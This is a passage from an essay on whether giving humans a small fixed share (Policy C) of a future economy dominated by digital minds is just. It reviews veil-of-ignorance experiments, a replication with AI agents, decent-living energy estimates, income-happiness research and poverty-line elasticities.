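| Equal resources | every individual equally | 1% | 1 part in 100 billion |
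| Equal welfare, or worst off first | more for humans, who need more resources | 55% | 1 part in 830 million |
| Upper limit on resources | anyone below the limit | 1% of individual holdings if all reach the limit | 1 part in 100 billion of individual holdings if all reach the limit |

Strict indifference permits C, but only in the way that rankings by shortfall permit both A and C. Anyone who thinks digital minds should have 99.99%, rather than just that they may, needs a second principle. Maximizing total welfare is the obvious candidate, and it gives humans no more than their threshold. With 100 digital minds per human, mild priority comes very close to C's figure, but this is a coincidence, since the human share would be about 0.1% if e were 10 instead of 120.

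In the smaller population, equality supports a much larger human share than Policy C does. Equal resources would give humans 100 times what they get under C, and equal welfare would give them over half of everything. A sufficientarian who chose either rule for dividing the surplus would object to C even if every human lived splendidly. In the larger population, C would give each human about 80,000 times the welfare of a digital mind. Because digital minds would be worse off, both equality and priority would favour giving them more than 99.99%. Equal welfare supports a human share above 0.01% only if there are fewer than about 1.2 million digital minds per human.

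These figures also depend on the assumption that human welfare is proportional to resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefits to humans to level off, in which case mild priority gives humans even less, because additional resources do so little for them. Putting the worst off first can instead give humans almost the whole surplus for hardly any benefit, if their welfare keeps rising by tiny amounts but never catches up with that of even modestly endowed digital minds. If human welfare has a maximum that humans can actually reach, their claim ends once they reach it, and digital minds receive the rest.

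## Experiments on whether people choose a guaranteed minimum

Policy C gives humans a minimum and leaves everything else to the minds that gain most from it. A simpler rule of the same form maximises a society's average income while keeping everyone's income above a set floor. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested whether people would choose that rule if they didn't yet know whether they would be rich or poor.

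The experiments grew out of a dispute between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average utility. Rawls argued that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's prediction. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of 98 experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland.

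### How the experiment worked

Five students at a time read about four rules for distributing income:

- Maximise the lowest income, which is a version of Rawls's principle.
- Maximise the average income, which is a version of Harsanyi's.
- Maximise the average, subject to a floor that the group sets.
- Maximise the average, subject to a limit that the group sets on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

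After passing a test on the rules, each student applied them to practice problems like the one below. The averages assume that 5% of people are in the top income class, 10% in the second, 50% in the third, 25% in the fourth, and 10% in the bottom class. These are the odds that *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives for the experiment.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Gap between highest and lowest |
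|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $20,750 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $19,150 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $19,850 | $17,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,050 | $6,000 |

Maximising the average leads to distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income leads to distribution 4. A floor of $13,000 leads to distribution 3, and a $15,000 limit on the gap leads to distribution 2. In the basic version, students drew a slip from a bag that showed their income class and what they would have earned under the other rules. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income.

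The group then had to agree on one rule for a final round with higher stakes. Members could propose their own rules, and they talked for about 25 minutes on average before voting in secret. If they agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the rule and again assigned the students to classes by lot. If they didn't, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The students didn't know which distributions were available, so they couldn't work out which rule would pay best.

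### What the groups chose

Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 63 (78%) chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average without a minimum, seven limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and only one maximised the lowest income. Rawls later accepted, in the introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, that a conception of justice could replace the difference principle with a guarantee of sufficient means for everyone and still be reasonable.

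The students' arguments often resembled sufficientarian ones. One wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care." Others worried that a high floor would discourage work, that poverty would lead to crime, or that a limit on the gap would stop them from getting rich themselves.

The groups differed much more on the size of the floor than on which rule to choose. Among the 61 groups that named a figure, the floor ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year for a household, with a mean of $12,169 and a median of $12,000. The means at the three North American sites were between about $10,300 and $11,300, slightly above what Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. The mean in Poland was $19,733.

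The level of the floor matters because the floor rule can produce the same result as either of its rivals. In the practice problem, a floor of $12,000 leads to distribution 1, as maximising the average would, while a floor of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, as following Rawls would. So the 78% who chose a floor did not necessarily favour the same distribution. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that students' backgrounds did not predict which rule their group chose, but a group's average support for redistribution explained 44% of the variation in floor levels.

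### Repeating the experiment in other settings

Researchers in Poland repeated the experiment while the country was still under communist rule. Nine groups chose a guaranteed minimum income, two chose to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and one chose to maximise the average. Seven others failed to agree, the only failures in the 83 experiments that required unanimity. The Polish experimenters asked groups to vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock, whereas North American groups could keep talking.

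Frohlich and Oppenheimer also removed every mention of justice from some versions of the experiment, and in others gave students a $40 credit and had them divide losses from it. Neither change made a significant difference to the floors, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on either side, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI agents playing university students. Of the 33 groups of agents, 29 chose a floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups used as a baseline. They report that the agents agreed more often, but the seven human groups that failed to agree appear to be the Polish groups that ran out of time. The difference is smaller among groups that reached agreement, where 97% of the AI groups and 85% of the human ones chose a floor.

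The agents' choices also depended on the model and the language of the instructions. With Chinese models, 15 groups chose a floor and 14 maximised the lowest income. With American models, 21 chose a floor and 4 maximised the lowest income. When the instructions were in Spanish, only 17 of 34 groups chose a floor and 15 failed to agree. The original results may well have been in the models' training data. Since the agents were playing human students and earned only symbolic payoffs, their choices are poor evidence of what AI systems would claim for themselves.

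Longer reflection can increase disagreement. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises a laboratory experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen, who asked some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before they made choices. They became less selfish but moved further apart, some towards equality and others towards efficiency. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to agree in order to control their pay, which may have made a compromise such as the floor more attractive.

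### Whether judgements change at the threshold

The floor people choose doesn't show how they value improvements above and below it. Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017), in *Needs as reference points*, studied this with 116 participants in Hamburg, most of them students. Participants imagined a regional parliament deciding how much living space to build for identical households. Half were told that each household needed 1,000 units for a decent life, and the other half were told nothing about needs. Everyone then rated the justice of eleven outcomes, ranging from 0 to 2,000 units per household, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

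When participants had no information about needs, their ratings rose in almost a straight line. Participants who knew the threshold gave 800 units an average rating of about 27% and 1,000 units about 70%. That step added 43 points, whereas the four steps before it added about 27 in total and the five after it added at most 30. A second task, in which participants compared neighbouring outcomes on a new scale, produced the same pattern.

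Most participants evidently don't accept the negative thesis, since their ratings kept rising after everyone had enough. But extra space required no sacrifice in this story, so participants may simply have disapproved of withholding it. The results fit the shift thesis only loosely, because an average step raised ratings by about the same amount on either side of the threshold. Crossing the threshold mattered most, and the ratings look more like the ranking from Bossert and colleagues that adds a fixed penalty for each person below it.

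Weiss and colleagues tested whether people care enough about the threshold to approve of upward transfers, from the very poor to someone just short of enough. They asked 117 new participants to rate distributions among four households. Even when every household was short of space, participants rated more equal distributions as more just, so they did not favour such transfers. They minded inequality less when they knew that everyone was below the threshold. Knowing that everyone was above it made no significant difference to how much they minded inequality, although a strict sufficientarian would expect their objections to disappear.

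In *Needs and justice*, a University of Oldenburg interview about the version of the housing study published in 2025, the philosopher Alexander Max Bauer explains that the combined curve, an average over participants, hides a variety of individual ideas about justice, and that the sample was not representative. The experimenters also supplied the threshold and described it as the minimum for a decent life, so the study shows that people respond to a threshold they are given but can't establish where it should be.

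### Giving more to those who need more

Humans would probably need far more resources than digital minds to reach their threshold, so it matters whether people accept unequal shares based on need. In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, Bauer and Romann asked 400 people from a German quota sample to divide a good between two people who had contributed equally but needed different amounts. Participants gave the needier person more than half, even when that person was responsible for their own need. They gave that person a still larger share when there was more than enough for both. Participants may have held back under scarcity because meeting the larger need would have left the other person short.

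Several related studies tested what happens when the needier person also produces less. Bauer (2025), in *Hot Off The Press*, reports that impartial participants partly compensate that person, but less willingly if the person is to blame for producing less or needing more. In an economy run by digital minds, humans would produce very little of the total output, but they could hardly be blamed for having human bodies. If people applied the same standards there, humans could expect some compensation, though perhaps not everything they need.

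All of these divisions were hypothetical. In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) observed actual choices in a laboratory, where they assigned different thresholds to members of small groups. Many participants took other people's thresholds into account, but they did so less often as the thresholds rose, with a sudden drop once a person needed more than an equal share.

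Whether humans would be above that point depends on how many digital minds there are. Suppose again that output is a million times today's and each of 10 billion humans needs $1 million a year. With a trillion digital minds, an equal share is about $119 million, far more than each human needs. With a billion trillion, it is about 12 cents, so each human would be asking for more than eight million times an equal share, a larger request than any laboratory group has faced.

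Traub, Schwaninger and colleagues found that people also gave more when information about the recipient's income supported the request. But Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2024) point out in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* that having to prove one's need can violate the dignity that the help is meant to protect. If the human share were fixed in advance, people would not have to justify their needs to digital minds every year.

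In *Winter is coming*, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) asked 100 German adults to rate the importance of four kinds of need. Survival came first, followed by decency, belonging and finally autonomy, which is Shields's main example. In a second study, 200 adults divided a scarce good between people with different kinds of need. The ratings suggest that popular support for a minimum is strongest at a level well below the fantastically good life that Bostrom and Shulman propose.

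### Why a floor in the laboratory differs from policy C

None of these experiments asked people to divide resources between humans and AI systems. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose for a society of people like themselves, and each had a selfish reason to want a floor because any of them could land in the bottom class. Policy C sets a minimum only for humans, and the people judging it already know they belong to that group.

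A closer test would not tell participants whether they would be a human or a digital mind. With 100 digital minds per human, each participant would have about a 99% chance of being a digital mind. A cautious participant would then want a guaranteed minimum for digital minds as well, which C doesn't include. The test would require participants to imagine being a digital mind and to decide whether a thousand copies count as a thousand individuals.

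The laboratory rule also treats wealth above the floor differently. It maximises average income, which a dollar raises by the same amount whoever receives it. If C and A produced equal wealth and everyone was above the floor, the rule would rank them equally. C would rank higher only if sharing made the economy larger, or if the aim were to maximise welfare rather than income. The students weren't choosing between people who benefit more from money and those who benefit less.

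The groups' mean floor was about 60% of the average income in the practice problem. In the economy with a trillion digital minds, C gives each human about $1.2 million a year, which is ample in absolute terms but only 1% of the average. Most groups named a dollar amount, so it is hard to know whether they cared about the amount itself or how it compared with other incomes. Two groups in Maryland made their floor depend on the average, and a group that thought this way might well reject C.

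The stakes were also small. In one practice example, the bottom class earned between $0.60 and $1.30, depending on the rule. A person choosing a rule for their whole life, or for all later generations of humans, might be far more cautious and insist on a much higher floor.

### What popular agreement can show about justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that their results have ethical weight because people who don't know their own position have to reason impartially. But such people can agree to a guaranteed minimum simply to insure themselves. Their agreement then shows how much risk they will accept with their own income, which may differ from what they think they owe to others.

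The political philosopher David Miller gives public opinion a more modest role. In *Needs-Based Justice*, he combines philosophical analysis with experiments to work out what need requires. Pölzler (2023), in *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy*, identifies two reasons behind this approach. First, philosophers may have unusual intuitions because of their social position or their attachment to a theory, and comparing their intuitions with other people's can expose the bias. Second, a principle of justice should be able to guide action, which it can't do if most people could never come to accept it.

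Both reasons allow that the public may be wrong. A widely shared judgement can come from prejudice or from the wording of the question. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, found that several biases known from choices about risk also affect choices about fair distribution. "Humans get one ten-thousandth of everything" and "every human gets $1.2 million a year" can describe the same policy, and people would probably judge it more harshly under the first description.

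The available samples are narrow as well. Of the 18 studies Pölzler counts in Miller's case for a principle of need, seven used participants from the United States and seven from Germany, and most relied on students. A principle popular in those countries might not be popular elsewhere.

Applying these experiments to the division of wealth between humans and digital minds raises a further problem, because only humans have taken part. Humans who approve of a guaranteed minimum for humans are judging in their own favour, which is the bias the veil of ignorance was supposed to remove. Their agreement could still make a human minimum politically stable as long as humans are in charge.

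## Measurements of what a good human life requires

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups agreed to have a floor much more readily than they agreed on its size. Researchers who study energy, happiness and wants have estimated what people need without relying on group agreement. Their estimates can be used for c in the Nc/W condition, though they measure quite different things.

### Energy for a decent life

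One approach is to list the goods a person needs and add up the energy needed to supply them. Most recent studies start from Rao and Min's list, called the decent living standards. They included a good only if it meets a basic need, doesn't stop other people from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) models a world in 2050 where everybody has the goods and services needed for a decent life and nobody has more. A household of four gets 60 square metres of floor space at about 20°C, with a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Everyone over ten has a phone. Each person gets 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of clean water a day, 4 kilograms of new clothes a year, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres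 of travel a year, depending on the country. The model also includes hospitals, and schooling from age 5 to 19.

All this takes 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, and between 13 and 18.4 in individual countries. These figures are for final energy, which is what reaches users after losses in power stations and refineries. A total of 15.3 gigajoules a year is a steady flow of about 485 watts, roughly five times what a human body uses. Food and travel each take about a fifth of the total.

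The model assumes the most efficient technology everywhere, including new buildings for the whole world. The figure rises to 24 gigajoules with somewhat higher consumption, to 26 with less advanced technology, and to 40 with both.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, reached a similar total by looking at each country's existing gaps. They estimate that decent living for everyone after 2040 would take 156 exajoules a year, or about 17 gigajoules each for nine billion people. The energy needed per person varies up to fourfold between countries because of differences in climate, urbanisation, diet and transport. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, mapped 96 studies and found that estimates vary most for transport. It takes almost half of the energy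 in an analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2021), compared with a fifth in the 2020 model.

Later work has raised the figures. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*, use an average of 22 gigajoules, which assumes current technology. They find that, with today's inequality within countries, a country must average 43 gigajoules, about twice the minimum, for its poorest tenth to reach that minimum. The world already uses 55 on average, but half of the countries they studied still fall short.

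The largest estimates come from McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*. They took British spending in 2012, cut it down to the items on the decent-living list, and traced the energy used along existing supply chains. This came to 89 gigajoules per person, even though their version of the list leaves out mattresses, cooking utensils, police and courts. A more generous basket, based on what focus groups of UK residents considered the minimum acceptable standard, takes 165 gigajoules. It includes university education, a working government, some meals out and holidays within the UK.

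Replacing the decent-living basket with the British one less than doubles the energy required. For a fairly similar list of goods, going from the best technology to today's supply chains multiplies it by almost six. Part of that gap is due to method, since models that add up individual goods tend to miss parts of the supply chain, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge. But the comparison suggests that the energy needed for a sufficient life depends at least as much on how people make things as on which things they count as necessary. An economy with very advanced AI would presumably make those things efficiently.

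### Humanity's share of the energy supply

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Shulman said that about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of it, which he thinks is close to the most that the Earth could sustain, would give such an economy about a million watts for every person alive. That is roughly 2,000 times the 485 watts in the lowest estimate.

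| Standard of living | Gigajoules per person a year | Watts per person | Share of a million watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 | 485 | 0.05% |
| Decent living, current technology | 22 | 700 | 0.07% |
| The same, with today's inequality within countries | 43 | 1,360 | 0.14% |
| Decent living, British supply chains | 89 | 2,820 | 0.28% |
| Good life by British standards | 165 | 5,230 | 0.52% |

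Every share in the table is larger than 0.01%, even though humans seem to need very little by this comparison. If policy C divided the Earth's power, which is a million watts per person, each human would get 100 watts. Producing, storing and cooking food takes about 95 watts in the 2020 model, so people could eat but would have almost no power left for anything else.

A 0.01% share would provide 485 watts per person only if the total were 4.85 million watts per person, about a fifth of all the sunlight the Earth receives. Meeting the British standard would require a total of 52 million watts per person, more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the standard version of C gives people a good life only if the economy gets energy from space or can provide that life with far less energy. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar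 energy and capacity to shed heat. Even a millionfold increase over the Earth's budget would raise each human's portion under C to 100 million watts, about 19,000 times what the British standard requires. If the economy stayed on Earth, humans would need about half of one per cent of the total to meet the British standard.

Labour would probably be less of a constraint. McElroy and O'Neill calculate that the British basket takes a 53-hour working week, counting work done abroad. Shulman estimates that a million watts could run 10,000 human-sized robots, or 100 watts for each. A robot working around the clock, 168 hours a week, could replace about three such workers, using about 33 watts for each.

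These studies support a low threshold. The decent-living list covers what people need to be healthy and take part in society, but Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say that having these things doesn't guarantee a good life. They also describe many of the items as specific to our time, so even this threshold may change.

### Income and happiness

If more money stopped making people happier above some income, that income would be a natural threshold. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton seemed to have found one. They reported, from more than 450,000 responses to a US survey, that day-to-day happiness rises with household income up to between $60,000 and $90,000 a year and then levels off.

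Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) contradicted this. He asked 33,391 employed American adults, through their phones, to rate how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found a plateau, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people at each income level. Their happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stops rising. In the middle of the distribution it keeps rising at the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rises faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 survey missed the continued rise among happier people because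 most people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions, so it measured misery but didn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, going from $15,000 to $30,000 adds as much happiness as going from $15 million to $30 million, so there is no income at which more money stops adding happiness. But an extra dollar adds about 1,000 times as much for someone earning $15,000 as for someone earning $15 million.

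The effect of income on happiness is small at every income level. Median happiness differs by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling of income. Killingsworth and colleagues note that in the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

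Policy A would give humans 10,000 times what they get under C, which is a little over 13 doublings. If the relation held that far, keeping everything would make people about 16 points happier than keeping 0.01%. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because the scale stops at 100. Someone who started at 65 and gained 1.2 points per doubling would reach 100 after about 29 doublings, which would make them about 500 million times richer. Policy C is meant for growth of roughly that size, and we can't tell from the data whether human happiness levels off with that much growth.

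Even if human welfare rises with the logarithm of income, there can be a fixed income above which extra money would do more good for others. Suppose every extra dollar gives digital minds the same welfare, however much money they already have, and that this equals what an extra dollar gives a human on $50,000 a year. A utilitarian would then give each human $50,000 a year and digital minds the rest, whether output was a thousand or a billion times today's. But that amount would fall if digital minds became more efficient at turning money into welfare, so it isn't a measure of when a human has enough.

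### Whether money is the cause

The plateau among unhappy people looks useful to a sufficientarian. If money stops relieving misery at $100,000, claims of justice might end there. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the remaining miseries may be ones money can't fix, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Frankfurt makes a similar remark about a person made miserable by a divorce.

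Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the data don't support this reading. The joint study compares different people at one time and doesn't adjust for any other differences between them. The least happy 15% at $50,000 and the least happy 15% at $500,000 are different groups, and may be unhappy for different reasons. A rise in income could solve all of one person's problems and none of another's, and we couldn't tell this from the curves. The objection seems right, and it makes $100,000 a weak candidate for the threshold.

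Gifts of money provide better evidence of causation. Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You* describes a study in which people received $10,000 each. Within the same country, recipients who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much happiness as those who earned $100,000. If the gift counted as a year's extra income, a logarithmic relation would predict a ratio of about seven, because the gift doubles the smaller income and adds a tenth to the larger. The gains therefore diminished with income, but more slowly than this predicts. However, a one-off gift is a poor test of how lifelong wealth affects happiness.

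According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth has since compared the 33,000 or so American workers with two wealthy groups from earlier research, one of millionaires around the world and one from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that life satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 for people earning around $15,000 a year, about 4.6 at $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for the wealthy.

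The wealthy are more satisfied than a logarithmic curve would predict. Going from an income of $15,000 to $100,000 is nearly three doublings and adds about half a point of satisfaction. At that rate, a score of 5.5 to 6 would take an income of several million dollars a year, but CBS News reports that some of the wealthy people in the study had total assets of only $3 million to $7.9 million. Either money matters more at the top or satisfied people are more likely to become rich. Evidence about the very richest is thin. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note that the Forbes sample was 49 people from the 1983 list.

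Comparisons between countries give similar results. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), a discussion paper, reports a roughly logarithmic relation between well-being and income, both between and within countries, with no sign that it ends once people have met their basic needs. *Economic development and emotional well-being* reports that emotional well-being has risen along with economic output in 33 European countries.

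However, well-being may depend on having more than others. In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and concluded that both absolute and relative income reduce negative emotions, but only relative income increases positive ones. If that holds generally, making all humans rich together would spare them much distress but add little joy. Humans who compared themselves with digital minds might even feel worse off under C than people do now.

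### How much money people want

A third method is to ask people how much money they would like to have. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*, explains that every prize had the same odds so that people wouldn't choose a smaller one because it seemed easier to win.

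In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Depending on the country, 8% to 39% of people chose the maximum. Those who did tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

These are lump sums, so they buy less than they may seem to. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* points out that $1 million comes to only $25,000 a year for someone with 40 years left to live. By the same arithmetic, $10 million is $250,000 a year. Policy C would provide that for everyone once output was about 170,000 times today's.

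Satisfying the minority who chose the maximum would cost vastly more. Suppose a fifth of humanity wanted $100 billion each, spread over 40 years, and everyone else wanted $10 million. That fifth would account for more than 99.9% of the total, and output would have to grow about 350 million-fold before 0.01% of it could cover the cost. Even this may be too low, because $100 billion was the largest prize on offer, and some people may never have enough if that means getting everything they want.

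The people who chose the maximum may not all want the money for themselves. They were more likely to say they would use it to help others, though Bain found that they didn't otherwise rate helping others as more important. If everyone already had enough, much of that use for the money would disappear.

The study supports a high but finite threshold for most people. However, the answer options rose in tenfold steps, so someone who wanted $3 million had to choose between $1 million and $10 million. More seriously, participants had today's goods in mind and were probably not considering what an extra thousand years of healthy life would cost. Economists have also objected that wants grow as people satisfy them.

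### What a larger share does not buy

Some parts of a good life depend very little on the size of the human share. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, looks at people who live without jobs, or who could. Lottery winners are the closest to humans under C, since they suddenly have far more money than they earned. In studies from the United States and Sweden, where average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, though many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

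Work evidently gives people something besides an income. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost pay can explain. When factories closed in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, the workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher risk of death that year and still had an 11% higher risk 20 years later.

But the harm seems to come less from not working than from having no choice about it. Most people who retire voluntarily stay about as happy as before, while the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel forced into it do much worse, even after researchers adjust for health and income. One study found that mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether their situation matched what they wanted, and that those who stayed at home but wished to work fared worst.

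The harm unemployment does also depends on social expectations. In Germany, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. British research suggests that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. An economy in which almost no human needed a job might therefore do less damage than unemployment does today. The transition would be harder, because some people would lose their jobs while others still had theirs.

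Replacing what work provides need not take much time or money. Older adults benefit from volunteering as little as an hour or two a week, especially if they feel appreciated. Social ties seem to survive the loss of a job fairly well. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and that those who withdraw from clubs and outings do so mainly for lack of money. A modest income would remove that obstacle, and wealth far beyond that would add little.

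Dependence is a more serious problem for the split. Women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, largely because many of them gave up paid work earlier in life. Gulf states long used oil money to give citizens well-paid government jobs and subsidies. When the oil price fell, governments cut subsidies and often responded to protests with repression. Humans who lived on payments from an economy they no longer ran would be similarly vulnerable, and larger amounts wouldn't protect them if someone else could stop the payments.

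These findings fit accounts based on capabilities, in which money can't compensate for a lack of control over one's life. They come from modern, mostly industrial societies with strong expectations about work, and many are correlations. Chan and colleagues also chose the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol, and left out trials of basic income. Still, choice mattered in several very different groups, which makes its importance the most convincing result in the review.

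### How high a threshold the measurements support

The measurements differ too much to average, but each can be compared with policy C. The table shows how much energy use or output would have to grow, with today's population, for 0.01% of it to cover each amount.

| Measure | Yearly amount per person | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 gigajoules | 2,800-fold, in energy use |
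| Good life by British standards | 165 gigajoules | 30,000-fold, in energy use |
| Income at which happiness levels off for the least happy | $100,000 | 70,000-fold, in output |
| Ideal life for most people | $250,000 | 170,000-fold, in output |
| Average happiness | no stopping point | none is enough |

The energy studies support a low threshold, while the study of wants supports a high one, at least for people whose wants are limited. The happiness data do not support a fixed threshold for the average person, and the plateau among unhappy people is too uncertain to establish one. A sufficientarian who relied on happiness would have to explain why justice requires nothing more above a threshold when having more would still make people slightly happier.

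If energy use and output both grew by 30% a year, a 0.01% share would cover decent living after about 30 years and most people's ideal life after about 46. Until then, humans would need a larger share than C gives them.

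## Records and surveys of how the threshold moves with wealth

Those waiting times assume that the threshold stays fixed while the economy grows thousands of times larger. But as economies have grown, people have usually raised their idea of what a household needs. If the threshold rises as fast as total wealth, no amount of growth will make 0.01% enough. The case for policy C therefore depends on how fast and why the threshold rises.

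### The linen shirt

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that linen isn't strictly a necessity, since the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without it. But he counted it as one in most of eighteenth-century Europe, because a respectable day-labourer there would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt".

In 1979, the British sociologist Peter Townsend concluded from changes of this kind that "the necessities of life are not fixed". He argued that no need is absolute, because society shapes needs. A standard of sufficiency that kept up only with prices would ignore new goods and new obligations. For want of a better criterion, Townsend proposed raising the standard in line with average real income, which amounts to a threshold elasticity of 1.

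The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) that a need can be absolute even if the goods that meet it change. He argues that Smith's labourer needs to be free from shame, not merely less ashamed than other people, and that this need is the same in every century, although the goods required to meet it have changed. For Sen, poverty is absolute when measured in capabilities and often relative when measured in commodities.

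Sen's other examples show how one household's wealth can raise another's costs without anyone feeling ashamed. A child in Western Europe might have been unable to follow the school programme without a television, while a child in Tanzania could manage without one. Buses may be bad where most families own cars, and shops may sell food in ways that make it hard to do without a freezer if most families have one.

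Sen also thinks a purely relative view of poverty gives absurd results for the very rich and the very poor. It could count people as poor because they can buy only one Cadillac a day when their neighbours can buy two. It could also have missed the Dutch famine of 1944–45, because hunger was so widespread.

Humans under policy C could be like the buyer of one Cadillac in Sen's example. With a trillion digital minds, the average human would get $1.2 million a year, about a hundredth of what the average digital mind gets. On Sen's view, the humans could still have a valid complaint, but they would have to name something they can't do. Sen says that the cost of adequate food varies little between rich and poor societies, while the cost of self-respect or of joining in community life varies enormously.

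Technology can also make a necessity cheaper. *On Adam Smith's linen shirt*, published by the free-market Adam Smith Institute, reports that one of the institute's writers bought a linen shirt in a sale for £4, and that a new one costs about half an hour's pay at the minimum wage. If avoiding shame in Britain still takes a lot of money, it is because custom now requires other goods.

### Poverty lines in rich and poor countries

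National poverty lines are the largest body of evidence on how the threshold moves with wealth. They are set well below what a good life requires, but how they change with income may also indicate how higher thresholds change. Our World in Data reports lines as low as $1.50 per person per day in the poorest countries and $30 or $40 in the richest, after adjusting for local prices. The economist Martin Ravallion found that the line averaged $1.25 a day in the 15 poorest countries and $25, twenty times as much, in the 15 richest.

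Ravallion and Chen (2011), in *Weakly Relative Poverty*, compared poverty lines with average consumption across developing countries. A country with 1% higher average consumption had a poverty line about 0.655% higher. But lines hardly rose until average consumption reached about $2 a day, then rose by about a third of each extra dollar.

Ravallion and Chen turned this pattern into a formula. If M is a country's average consumption per person per day, in 2005 prices, its poverty line is $1.25 or $0.60 + M/3, whichever is larger. They call such lines weakly relative because they rise with average income, but less than proportionally. They reject fully proportional lines because these would make sense only if people cared only about their relative income, or if taking part in society cost almost nothing in the poorest places.

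In the model, a person's welfare is log Y − r log M, where Y is their own income, M is other people's income, and r measures how much M detracts from welfare. If M rises by 1%, Y has to rise by r% to keep welfare constant, so r is the elasticity of the threshold. At r = 0.6, a person whose income doubles along with everyone else's gains only 40% as much welfare as if theirs alone had doubled.

The World Bank publishes a societal poverty line, which Jolliffe and Prydz derived from 699 national poverty lines (*Societal Poverty*, 2021). In 2017 prices, it is $2.15 a day or $1.15 plus half the country's median daily income, whichever is larger. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median.

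| Line | Daily amount per person | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank extreme poverty line | $3.00 | 0 |
| Ravallion and Chen | the larger of $1.25 and $0.60 + a third of the average | 0 at first, then about 0.5, rising towards 1 |
| World Bank societal line | the larger of $2.15 and $1.15 + half the median | 0 at first, then about 0.5, rising towards 1 |
| European Union | 60% of the median | 1 |

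The elasticity of 1 in Europe is weak evidence about what Europeans need, because the poverty line there is defined as proportional to income. The United States is about as rich and uses an absolute line, which rises only with prices. Elasticity may seem to reach 1 in the richest countries partly because so many of their statisticians chose a proportional rule.

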